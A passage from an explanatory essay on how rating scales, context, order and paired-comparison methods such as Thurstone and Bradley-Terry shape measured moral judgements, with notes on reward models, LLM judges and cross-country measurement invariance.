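If ratings are equally reliable in every round, as the formula assumes, random error weakens all three correlations equally, while real change accumulates and weakens the one between rounds 1 and 3 most. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation was 0.66 between rounds 1 and 2 and 0.74 between rounds 2 and 3. If the correlation between rounds 1 and 3 were 0.66, reliability would be 0.74, and error would explain most of the movement in the first week. If it were 0.55, reliability would be 0.89, and most of that movement would be real change. Anyone can calculate the missing correlation from the study's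 public data.

Even then, we couldn't tell from the numbers whether a real change was an improvement. Keswani and colleagues found that their most consistent participants relied more and more on the one or two features they cared about most. These people may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should learn from their early answers, or they may have been working out what they really thought, which would make their later answers the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

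## Does the rating scale change the answer?

Two people may both answer −3, and do so again a week later, but mean different things by it, because the labels on a scale are relative. Chituc (2025) gives the example of someone with a small house and a big dog. Nobody concludes that the dog is larger than the house, because "small" is relative to other houses and "big" is relative to other dogs.

The meaning of "very wrong" also depends on what the rater compares the act with. A hospital's privacy officer may call the nurse's snooping very wrong because it is worse than most breaches they see at work. A homicide detective may call it slightly wrong. The two could still agree on how it compares with shoplifting or a punch in the face.

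### The range and the rank

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which predicts how the surrounding cases move a rating. Raters tend to use equal stretches of the scale for equal stretches of the range they have seen. They also tend to use each category about equally often. The rating is a compromise between these two habits. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes it as

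J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the proportion of the range that lies below the case, F is the case's percentile rank in the set divided by 100, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating is 1 + 6J.

Suppose we knew the true severity of some acts on a scale from 0 to 100, and raters gave range and rank equal weight. If an act of severity 40 appears with acts of severity 10, 20, 30 and 100, it lies a third of the way up the range, so R is (40 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.33. Three of the other four acts are milder, so F is 0.75. The average of R and F is 0.54, which gives a rating of 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the same act appears with acts of severity 20, 70, 90 and 100, R and F are both 0.25, and the rating is 2.5.

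| Severity of the act | Rating among 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | Rating among 20, 40, 70, 90, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | – |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.2 | – |
| 40 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 70 | – | 4.4 |
| 90 | – | 5.9 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The ratings put the acts in the right order within each set, but comparing ratings between sets can reverse that order. The act of severity 30 gets 3.2 in the milder set, while the act of severity 40 gets only 2.5 in the harsher one, so a researcher who compared the two ratings would wrongly conclude that the first act was worse.

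A reliability coefficient calculated within one of these sets would not reveal the problem, because raters who saw the same five acts and followed the formula exactly would give identical ratings and repeat them a week later.

Parducci tested the theory with small sums of money. Participants turned over cards to win a few cents at a time and rated each win from 1 ("Very Dissatisfying") to 7 ("Very Satisfying"). For one group the wins ran from 1 to 21 cents and most were near the top of that range. For the other they ran from 7 to 27 cents and most were near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average. The theory implies that the mean judgement will be

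mean J = 0.5 + w × (mean of the cases − midpoint of the range) ÷ range

With w at 0.5, this gives about 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. The observed means were 4.5 and 3.4. All 30 people in the second group averaged below 4.5.

The formula also predicts that adding a more extreme act will lower the ratings of the other acts. If an act of severity 200 replaces the act of severity 100 in the harsher set above, the rating of the severity-90 act falls from 5.9 to 4.4. The average of all five ratings falls from 4.15 to about 3.6, although the set now contains a worse act. A researcher who adds a massacre to a questionnaire about office misconduct should therefore expect people to rate the misconduct more leniently.

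Parducci's evidence comes from ratings of money, the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces, not from moral ratings. The mean ratings differed in the predicted direction in all ten comparisons he lists, most of them from experiments he ran alone or with co-authors.

Some evidence suggests that moral severity may behave like these other quantities. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude*, a 2017 paper in *Experimental Psychology*, people picked the more severe violation in every possible pair from a list of 20. Their response times showed two patterns familiar from judgements of size. In the distance effect, people answer faster when the two things are further apart. In the semantic congruity effect, they answer faster when the question fits the things compared, such as when they pick the larger of two large animals rather than the smaller.

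*Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, a 2013 paper, comes closer to a direct test. Laypeople judged how appropriate various prison sentences were. They judged the same sentence about four times stricter when it was the second longest under consideration than when it was the fifth longest. Rank had this effect even though prison sentences are measured in a clear unit, time.

Raters also compare the conduct they are rating with what they think other people do. In another part of the same research, people estimated how their illegal software downloading compared with others'. On average, they believed that 84% of people downloaded more than they did. Their believed rank predicted how serious they thought their own conduct was, but the amount they downloaded did not. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who want to excuse themselves may persuade themselves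 that everyone else is worse. Still, it suggests that two raters can answer the same questionnaire with different comparisons in mind.

### Does the context change the opinion or only the number?

When people rate an act as less bad because a worse case has joined the set, they may have come to think better of the act, or they may think of it exactly as before and have moved the boundary between "bad" and "very bad". Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) tried to separate these two explanations in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, but they used ratings of academic performance, not moral ratings.

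Mellers and Birnbaum recruited 160 undergraduates to rate imaginary students from 1 ("Very Very Bad performance") to 9 ("Very Very Good performance"). Most of the raters saw scores from two exams. Forty of the students appeared in two classes, one where most students did badly and one where most did well. The raters gave these 40 higher ratings in the weak class. Mellers and Birnbaum then estimated the impression each exam score made on the raters, separately from how the raters turned an overall impression into a rating. The impressions were almost identical in the two classes, and only the choice of rating had changed.

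If moral ratings work the same way, a lower rating after a massacre doesn't show that anyone has become more tolerant. A change in ratings over time, or a difference between two surveys, would also be poor evidence of a change in moral views unless the cases were the same.

The context also changed how the two exams appeared to combine. When the score on one exam was high, the score on the other made less difference to the rating in the weak class and more difference in the strong class. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one score depends on the other. Most individual raters showed the pattern of their class, 39 of 52 in the weak class and 37 of 54 in the strong one. In both classes, however, the underlying impressions added up.

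Many findings in moral psychology are interactions, such as the claim that a person's intentions matter more for some kinds of wrong than for others. Mellers and Birnbaum's result means that the choice of scenarios can produce or hide such an interaction. Assuming equal steps between categories can also hide one. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) repeated an experiment in which Kupfer and colleagues had found no difference in the role of intent, and found a small one. Kupfer and colleagues' original data also showed a statistically significant difference when analysed with a model that uses only the order of the answers.

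### A cruel prank and a war crime

Researchers often give each participant only one case so that no other case can influence the rating. Greenwald (1976) pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* that seeing a single case is also a context.

In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed that comparing ratings from different groups can put two items in the wrong order. One group rated how large the number 9 is, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group rated the number 221. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum attributed this to people comparing 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers.

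Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026) found the same kind of result for moral ratings in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, published in *Cognition*. The prank humiliated its victim, while the war crime was an internationally recognised one and involved murder. Across nine experiments, separate groups of people readily rated the prank as immoral as the war crime, or more so. According to Chituc's summary of the work, when the same people rated both acts on the scale, they rated the war crime as worse.

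Chituc and colleagues then replaced the labelled scale with magnitude estimation, a method from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. The researcher assigns a number to a benchmark act, and raters score other acts as multiples of that number, with no upper limit. If stealing a bicycle counts as 10, an act that seems three times as wrong gets 30 and an act that seems half as wrong gets 5. With this method, the war crime was rated clearly worse than the prank, whether people rated the two acts together or separately.

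The obvious explanation is that both groups now had to judge the acts against the same benchmark, rather than judging the prank against other pranks, for example. Magnitude estimation also removes the verbal labels and the upper limit, and either change could have helped. An upper limit alone could make the two acts look equally bad, because nobody can rate either one above the top category, but it could not make the prank's average higher than the other act's.

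The older result with numbers supports the explanation less than it first seems to. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) argues that 9 and 221 do not make people think of different sets of numbers for comparison. It attributes the effect to the instructions and to the answer scale, which ran from 1 to 10. Perhaps 9 looked large partly because it was near the top of that scale. This can't fully explain the moral result, where people rated a prank rather than a number, but it shows that a strange difference between two groups can have a more mundane cause than the comparisons people make.

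Chituc and colleagues also applied their method to a recent study of moral luck, the question of how far chance outcomes should affect our judgement of an act. For example, two drivers run the same red light, but only one kills a pedestrian. Magnitude estimation led to essentially the opposite conclusion from the labelled scale. This could happen because people who read only about the fatal driver may compare the act with other killings, while people who read only about the lucky driver compare it with other traffic offences. The two groups could then give the same rating even though they judge the acts differently. This case is more worrying than the prank because people already know that murder is worse than humiliation, but they could easily mistake an error about moral luck for a real finding.

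Showing people both cases doesn't always reveal a mistake so plainly. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 people in total, that compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated the acts separately, but judged the indirect killing worse when they rated the two together. One possible reason is that the number of people saved is hard to appreciate without another number to compare it with.

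It isn't clear which of these answers is better. Someone who thinks the number of lives saved should matter a lot will prefer the joint ratings. A critic could reply that the comparison draws attention to the numbers and away from how the killing is done. Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot to suit the task. If they are right, there may be no settled opinion for a better scale to measure.

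### Which case comes first

People also treat a pair of wrongs differently depending on which one they judge first. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 adults in the United States. Participants who judged the lesser wrong first readily condemned the greater one more strongly. Those who judged the greater wrong first distinguished less between the two, and often condemned them equally.

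Geiser (2022) found the same asymmetry in prison sentences. Participants sentenced pairs of offenders, such as a drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one person, or a man who punched an elderly victim and a man who attacked one with a knife. They gave the two offenders more similar sentences when they considered the greater wrong first.

This result is unexpected under range-frequency theory, which predicts that a driver who killed one person should look less bad, and so get a lower rating, after a driver who killed three. People may not want to seem to play down the lesser wrong, as the title *Reluctance to Downplay* suggests. Vague labels can't explain the effect, because the prison sentences are in years, and a year is the same length for everyone.

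The order of moral dilemmas matters in a similar way. People who have just judged whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others tend to be harsher about diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Judging the diversion first has much less effect on how people judge the push.

Researchers usually deal with order effects by shuffling the cases for each rater, so that no case always benefits from its position. Order still influences each person's answers, however, and adds to the disagreement between raters. When a model judge scores several cases in one session, its earlier scores can also influence its later ones.

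### A scale with no middle

A rating scale has a middle option only if the number of options is odd. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* used six options, from "not at all" to "definitely", for questions such as how appropriate it is to push a stranger off a bridge. The even number was meant to stop people from favouring the centre of the scale and to encourage them to take a clear stance.

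*Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment* (2017) shows that the number of answers on a scale can change people's judgements qualitatively, not just move them up or down a little. In the experiments, people compared two options and rated whether the difference between them mattered morally. With an odd number of answers, a rater can choose the middle one to say that it doesn't. With an even number, the rater has to favour one of the options, which suggests that there must be a moral difference. Further tests ruled out several explanations of the effect as simple measurement distortion.

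Even without any such suggestion, the choice of scale can change the reported result. Suppose 100 people compare two lies on a seven-point scale. Thirty think the first lie is worse, 10 think the second is worse, and 60 choose the midpoint. A six-point scale has no midpoint, so those 60 have to pick a side. If they split evenly, 60 people now rate the first lie as worse and 40 the second. Researchers would report that most people see no difference between the lies if they used the seven-point scale, but that most people condemn the first lie more if they used the six-point scale.

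Whether a scale has a midpoint also affects measures of stability. In the retest study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, a person who was torn about a dilemma could choose the neutral 4 in both weeks and count as consistent. On a six-point scale, the same person would have to pick a side each time and might pick different sides. The share of people who reverse their verdict could therefore rise without anyone becoming less sure.

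Keeping the middle option also has a drawback, because people who think the considerations balance choose the same number as people who have no opinion or don't want to answer.

### What a benchmark can't fix

Researchers used magnitude estimation for moral questions long before the prank experiments. The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied it to the seriousness of crimes in the 1960s. The National Survey of Crime Severity later used it with a large sample of Americans, with the theft of a bicycle as the benchmark.

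Other researchers have since borrowed the survey's results to give meaning to the points on an ordinary scale. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, 151 undergraduates rated wrongness from 0 ("not wrong at all") to 100 ("most wrong"), with six crimes marked along the way as scale anchors:

| Point on the scale | Crime given as an anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Noise disturbance |
| 10 | Assault with a lead pipe, causing injury |
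| 20 | Stabbing, causing injury |
| 35 | Stabbing, causing death |
| 50 | Rape resulting in death |
| 70 | Planting a bomb that kills 20 people |

These anchors give every rater the same comparisons, which plain labels don't. But they suit violent crime much better than everyday wrongs. The nurse's snooping, like most lies and broken promises, would presumably fall somewhere between a noisy party and an assault with a lead pipe. A scale for ordinary misconduct would need anchors much closer together.

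A single benchmark raises the same difficulty. Suppose two people think equally badly of the nurse, but one thinks stealing a bicycle is trivial and the other thinks it is as bad as the snooping. If the theft counts as 10, the first person may rate the nurse 30 and the second will rate her 10. The data would then show a disagreement about the nurse when the two people disagree only about the bicycle. A benchmark works best when people already agree on how bad it is, and researchers have to establish that separately.

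The severity of the benchmark may matter too. If people are reluctant to give a lesser wrong a low rating after judging a greater one, using murder as the benchmark would probably compress the ratings of milder acts. A mild benchmark would let raters rate worse acts upwards from it, which they seem to do more freely.

People also differ in how they use numbers. *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, which discusses ratings of feelings rather than moral judgements, notes that such methods assume people can measure and directly report the intensity of their own feelings. An ordinary rating scale assumes that they can divide that intensity into equal steps. Magnitude estimation is more demanding because raters have to judge ratios. In the crime anchors above, a bomb that kills 20 people scores only twice as high as a stabbing that kills one. Raters probably know the bombing is far worse but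 use numbers that grow more slowly than their condemnation, though they may really think it is only twice as wrong.

A common way to describe this habit is with an exponent, b:

rating = benchmark's number × (severity of the act ÷ severity of the benchmark)^b

Suppose two people both think an act is 16 times as bad as a benchmark rated 10. The one whose exponent b is 1 will rate the act 160, and the one whose b is 0.5 will rate it 40. They would rank any list of acts in the same order, but their numbers would look like a serious disagreement. Because a few people give enormous numbers, researchers usually average such ratings with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratings. For ratings of 20 and 2,000, the ordinary mean is 1,010 and the geometric mean is 200. The geometric mean keeps one person from dominating the average, but it doesn't correct for differences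 in b.

A benchmark also cannot show whether one person condemns wrongdoing more strongly than another. Chituc and Scholl (2025), in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*, explain why using the example of the painter El Greco. His oddly elongated figures can't be explained by the theory that an astigmatism made him see the world stretched, because he would have seen his canvas stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Similarly, someone who feels all anger more intensely will also have a more intense idea of "very angry", so their ratings will look like everyone else's. With magnitude estimation, a person who finds every wrong three times as bad as you do will also find the benchmark three times as bad, and will give the same multiples as you.

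Chituc and Scholl replicated the finding that women rated their anger as more intense than men did on ordinary labelled scales. The difference disappeared when they used the general Labeled Magnitude Scale, which taste researchers developed to compare sensations between people. According to Chituc, the sample was large enough to detect even a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation with near certainty.

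The top of that scale refers to sensations of every kind, so that a rater can't set it by thinking only of anger. The version in *Spacetop*, a collection of brain-imaging data, is a semicircle running from "No sensation" at 0 degrees to "Strongest sensation of any kind" at 180. "Moderate" is at 29 degrees, "Strong" at 64 and "Very Strong" at 98, so almost half of the scale lies above "Very Strong". If the seven labels were evenly spaced, "Very Strong" would be at 150 degrees, with only a sixth of the scale above it.

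A moral version of the taste scale might run from "not wrong at all" to "the worst thing anyone could do". Raters could then place a war crime far above a cruel prank. The scale would still depend on people having a similar idea of that endpoint, just as the taste scale depends on people having had, or being able to imagine, comparably strong sensations.

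## Is comparing two acts more reliable than rating each one?

Researchers can avoid the question of what "very wrong" means by asking raters which of two acts is worse instead of asking for a number. The privacy officer and the homicide detective may use a scale very differently, but both can say whether the nurse's snooping is worse than shoplifting.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to turn many choices between two acts into a scale. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including vagrancy, forgery and homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and had to guess if the two seemed equal. 75.4% of them marked forgery as more serious than bootlegging.

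Thurstone proposed measuring how far apart two offences are by the size of the majority that thinks one is worse. If 90% of people think A is worse than B, but only 55% think B is worse than C, then the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

### From majorities to distances

Thurstone's law of comparative judgment links majorities to distances. It assumes that people's impressions of an offence vary around an average. In the simplest case, the impressions of every offence follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation, σ, and impressions of different offences vary independently. Let a and b be the average seriousness of offences A and B.

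The difference between a rater's impressions of A and B then also follows a normal curve, with an average of a − b and a standard deviation of σ√2. The rater chooses A whenever this difference is above zero, so

proportion choosing A = Φ((a − b) ÷ σ√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Nobody can observe σ, but σ√2 is the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit of the scale. This leaves

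proportion choosing A = Φ(a − b)

The formula can also convert a proportion back into a distance. A 50% split means the offences are equally bad, 69% means A is half a unit worse, and 84% means it is one unit worse.

The model can be tested because its distances should add up. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale*, Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz (2022) asked 219 Polish students to compare all 45 pairs of ten offences. 64% thought assault with severe injury was worse than domestic violence, a distance of 0.36, and 80% thought domestic violence was worse than identity theft, a distance of 0.84. These distances add up to 1.20, so the model predicts that about 88% would think assault was worse than identity theft, and 89% did.

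Distances rarely add up this neatly across a whole list, so Thurstone averaged each offence's distances from all the others. The resulting scale can contradict the majority's choice between two offences. In his data, 56% of the students judged homicide more serious than rape, but rape ranked highest on the scale because it beat the other 17 offences by larger margins on average.

Thurstone checked the fit by using the scale to calculate what proportion of students should think one offence was worse than another, this time letting the spread of impressions differ between offences. He calculated 83% for seduction over forgery, and the actual figure was 82%. Some other pairs were off by 8 or 9 percentage points. This is a good fit, but he was predicting the same choices he had used to build the scale. He also didn't ask anyone twice, so we can't tell how often the students would have reversed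 a close choice, as participants in the kidney studies did.

### The same offences seventy years later

Coombs (1967), in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later*, repeated the study with a similar group of American students. Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, reviews this and later replications. The 1960s students ranked the offences in a broadly similar order, but rape had fallen to second place, and the other sex offences had dropped relative to violence and property crimes. A 1977 study found that sex offences had fallen further.

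Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the original 171 pairs to 260 college students. Homicide came out as the most serious crime and vagrancy as the least, as in the 1960s. The new scale values correlated at 0.51 with those from 1927. Stone considers the two sets remarkably similar, which seems generous because they share only about a quarter of their variance. The clearest outlier was bootlegging, which students had judged more serious during Prohibition.

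These changes are all relative. Sex offences would fall on the scale whether students became more tolerant of them or stricter about everything else, because students would make the same choices in both cases.

### The logistic version and reward models

The Bradley-Terry model, which the kidney researchers fitted to each participant's choices, is a close relative of Thurstone's. As the Wikipedia article *Law of comparative judgment* explains, the main change is to replace the normal curve with a logistic one:

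proportion choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

| Share who think A is worse | Distance, Thurstone | Distance, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 69% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 84% | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

For fairly close pairs, the Bradley-Terry distance is about 1.6 or 1.7 times Thurstone's, so the choice of curve hardly matters. The ratio grows to almost 2 when nearly everyone picks the same act.

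Developers usually train reward models on human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model gives each of two answers a score, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first answer. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the predicted probability is 88%. Scores of −5 and −7 give the same 88%, so this training doesn't determine which scores mean that an answer is acceptable.

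The formula also helps readers judge the size of a reported difference. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) used Bradley-Terry scores to compare the moral reasoning of language models with that of people. On forming clear moral conclusions, Llama 3.3's answers scored 0.20 higher than the human answers, a statistically significant difference. By the formula, a rater would have a 55% chance of preferring the model's answer, so the advantage was small.

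### What the choices leave out

Comparison removes differences in how people use a scale, because a lenient rater and a strict one will make the same choices if they rank the acts in the same order. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that comparing is simple enough for untrained people, while direct rating requires careful training in which number to give.

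However, the scale has no natural zero point. Thurstone put vagrancy at zero only because it was the least serious offence on his list. Adding 10 to every value on the scale would not change the choices it predicts. If everyone thinks reading a neighbour's medical file is worse than reading their postcards, we still don't know whether either act is acceptable. People need to know this to set a pass mark for a benchmark or to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse altogether.

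The distances are also easy to misread, because they depend on how consistently people choose one act as worse, not directly on how much worse they think it is. Nearly everyone would say that stealing £11 from a charity box is worse than stealing £10, so the two thefts would be very far apart on Thurstone's scale. If half of people think abortion is far worse than arson and the other half think the reverse, the two would have the same value. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, found that pooled choices hid distinct subgroups of this general kind, even though the scale fitted the averages very well.

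Thurstone's distance is not finite for unanimous pairs, and it is unstable for nearly unanimous ones. Moving from a 50% to a 51% majority changes the distance by only 0.025, but moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.27. With 219 raters, one percentage point is about two people. Trynes describes a rule of thumb from the psychologist Allen Edwards to discard any pair with a majority of 98% or more, which would remove nine of the 45 pairs in the Polish data.

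Small panels make this worse. *Scruples* (2020), one of the main sources of moral labels for AI, had five crowd workers choose the less ethical of two everyday actions. All five judged asking a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Even if two actions were only one unit apart, five independent raters would all choose the same one 42% of the time, so a 5–0 vote gives little information about the size of the difference.

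The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of acts. A hundred acts make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on a system for testing language models, rejects pairwise judging for this reason, although it describes the method as usually more reliable. Researchers can compare only some of the pairs, as *Scruples* did by using each action at most twice, but then a scale depends on long chains of comparisons. Best-worst scaling is more efficient because raters see four items and pick the highest and the lowest, which settles five of the six pairs with two answers.

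Both models assume that one dimension underlies the choices. A rater might think A is worse than B because it does more harm, B worse than C because it is more dishonest, and C worse than A because it is crueller. No single scale can represent all three judgments. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found inconsistencies of this kind in 10.8% of samples judged by a smaller Llama 3 model and 7.6% of those judged by a larger one. The Llama models were judging the general quality of answers, not morals.

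A forced choice, like a rating scale with no midpoint, gives raters no way to express indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to compare the value of lives in different countries. The models appeared to rank countries when the scale had no midpoint, but the pattern was very different when they could say that the lives had equal value.

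Thurstone's method still works when people have no preference between two acts, provided they guess at random, because each act will then be chosen about half the time. Models may instead break every tie in the same way, for example by choosing whichever option comes first. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two situations is morally worse, and therefore presents every pair in both orders.

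### Ratings and comparisons tested

Separate studies don't show higher agreement when people compare two acts than when they rate each one. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the preferable action in each of 100 moral dilemmas and often disagreed. In *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), three people rated how morally acceptable an action was in a pictured situation, and agreement was much higher. *MindTailor* (2026) reports how often three model judges agreed on which of two emotional-support answers was better, but this is not a moral question.

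| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Moral Safety in LLMs* | People choose between two actions | Kappa about 0.32–0.36 |
| Park and colleagues | People rate actions from 1 to 5 | Ordinal alpha 0.74 |
| *MindTailor* | Model judges choose an answer or a tie | 66–76% of pairs |
| *MindTailor* | The same choices, without ties | 82–91% of pairs |

The first two rows can't be compared fairly, because dilemmas are hard by design, while the actions in *MM-SCALE* ranged from clearly unacceptable to clearly acceptable, which raises alpha. *MM-SCALE* also asked people to reconfirm any rating that differed from a model's prediction by at least a point, which may have made their ratings more alike. In the last two rows, leaving out every pair that either judge called a tie raises agreement by about 15 percentage points, largely because it removes close cases.

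A proper test would give the same acts to the same kind of people in both formats. Landy, Lemli and colleagues came close to this in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), which gave 134 undergraduates the same kind of paired killings as in their comparison of joint and separate ratings. The direct killing saved 100 people and the indirect one saved five. Those who chose between the two favoured the direct killing in 54% of pairs, and those who rated both favoured it in 52%. In a separate session, the students filled in the number of lives that would make the two acts equally right. Their answers implied that the direct killing was better in 86% of pairs.

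Choosing and rating gave almost the same overall result, while a third method that should have been equivalent did not. The experiment doesn't show which format gives steadier answers, because nobody repeated the same task.

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, point out that in many earlier tests, raters saw both options when they chose but only one at a time when they rated. Differences between the two formats may therefore come from seeing the options together rather than from choosing between them. If so, researchers could get much of the benefit of comparison by showing acts side by side and still asking for ratings.

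*Fallible but improvable* (2026) provides evidence that people rate cases more consistently when they see them together. In its main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. At first they gave the two cases different ratings 62% of the time. When they rated the cases again, the total gap between the paired ratings shrank by an average of 38% for people who saw both cases on one screen, and by 23% for people who saw them separately. Some people may have copied the same number across to look consistent.

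Seeing cases together can also change the principle people apply. Barak Corren et al. (2016) studied pairs of dilemmas that people usually judge differently depending on whether the harm is intended or a side effect. When participants considered both dilemmas together, they dropped this distinction and either favoured acting in both, to save more lives, or rejected acting in both. This made each person's judgments more consistent across the two dilemmas, but may have increased disagreement between participants.

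Outside ethics, people have sometimes been more reliable when comparing items than when rating each one. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko et al. (2017) had people judge how positive or negative words and phrases were. With the same number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale. In other studies, the format made little difference to the order. Dębicka and colleagues' students put the ten offences in the same order whether they compared pairs or ranked the whole list. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct ratings of political texts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with a Bradley-Terry scale built from other people's pairwise choices.

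The evidence on model judges is more mixed, and most of it concerns general answer quality. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites research in which models marked essays much better by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time. It also notes that models tend to give many items the same score. But *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that model judges did not compare software work accurately and consistently.

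Tripathi and colleagues tested how easily style misleads model judges in each format. They took pairs of answers that four open models from 2024 had already judged, and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they chose between the two, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

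In another test, both answers followed all the instructions equally well. Separate scores were equal for 85–93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but the same judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. When two answers are equally good, an irrelevant feature can decide the choice, and if it always decides in the same direction, the Bradley-Terry formula will turn those choices into a large difference in estimated quality. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a comparison more assertive. Those chatbots rose sharply in the ranking based on direct choices, but the ranking based on separate scores changed much less.

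## Does a rating mean the same thing in different countries?

Asking people which of two acts is worse removes differences in how they use a scale, but multi-country surveys and annotation projects mostly ask for numbers. Researchers compare the national averages, and AI developers often pool the ratings into a single training set. Both uses require measurement invariance, which means that equal scores represent equal levels of the judged quality in different groups. Without it, a 4 from one country and a 5 from another may express the same opinion.

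Ratings are invariant across countries if the same rating means the same thing in each, even when the countries disagree. Thermometers in Oslo and Cairo give different readings, but we can compare them because a degree is the same in both cities. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains that without invariance, ratings can show a difference between countries that hold the same views, or hide a difference between countries that don't. It adds that very few comparative studies check for invariance.

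### Intercepts and loadings

The usual tests start from an equation for each answer:

rating = intercept + loading × latent attitude + error

The latent attitude is one we can't observe directly, such as how strongly a person condemns invasions of privacy. The loading is how many points the rating rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the rating we would expect from someone whose attitude is zero.

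Suppose people in two countries rate the nurse who read a neighbour's file, from 1 ("not wrong") to 7 ("extremely wrong"). In both countries, the average attitude is 2 and the loading is 1.5. The intercept is 1 in country A and 2 in country B, perhaps because B's word for "wrong" is milder. The average rating is then 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 in A and 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5 in B. A researcher who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that people in B care more about privacy.

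Unequal loadings also distort comparisons. If the loading were 1.5 in country A and 0.5 in country B, a change in attitude that raised ratings by three points in A would raise them by only one point in B.

Researchers can't separate the intercept from the attitude using only one question, so they ask several about the same attitude and test for three levels of invariance.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
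|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which attitude | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the attitude relates to age, income and so on |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average attitudes |

At each level, researchers force more of the model to be equal across countries and measure how much worse the model fits the answers. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is perfect. Under a widely used rule, researchers accept equal loadings or equal intercepts if imposing them lowers the CFI by no more than about 0.01.

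These tests can miss a bias that affects every question equally. If B's intercept is a point too high for the nurse but not for gossip or for reading someone's postcards, the question about the nurse will stand out. But if every intercept is a point too high and the loadings are all equal, the model will fit perfectly and the scale will pass all three tests, even though the estimate of B's average attitude is too high.

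### Habits of answering, and translation

Some people choose the ends of a scale whatever the question. If this habit is more common in one country, its people will seem to condemn theft and approve of charity more strongly than people elsewhere, even if their opinions are the same.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. This habit can distort scores on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures support for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Agreeing with any of the scale's nine statements, such as that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them, raises the score. A country where people agree readily will therefore look more utilitarian. Including statements worded in the opposite direction would cancel some of this effect.

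People may also compare themselves with their neighbours. Someone who says family loyalty matters a great deal to them may mean that it matters more to them than to most people they know. If everyone rated themselves this way, every country's average would be near the middle of the scale, however much the countries differed.

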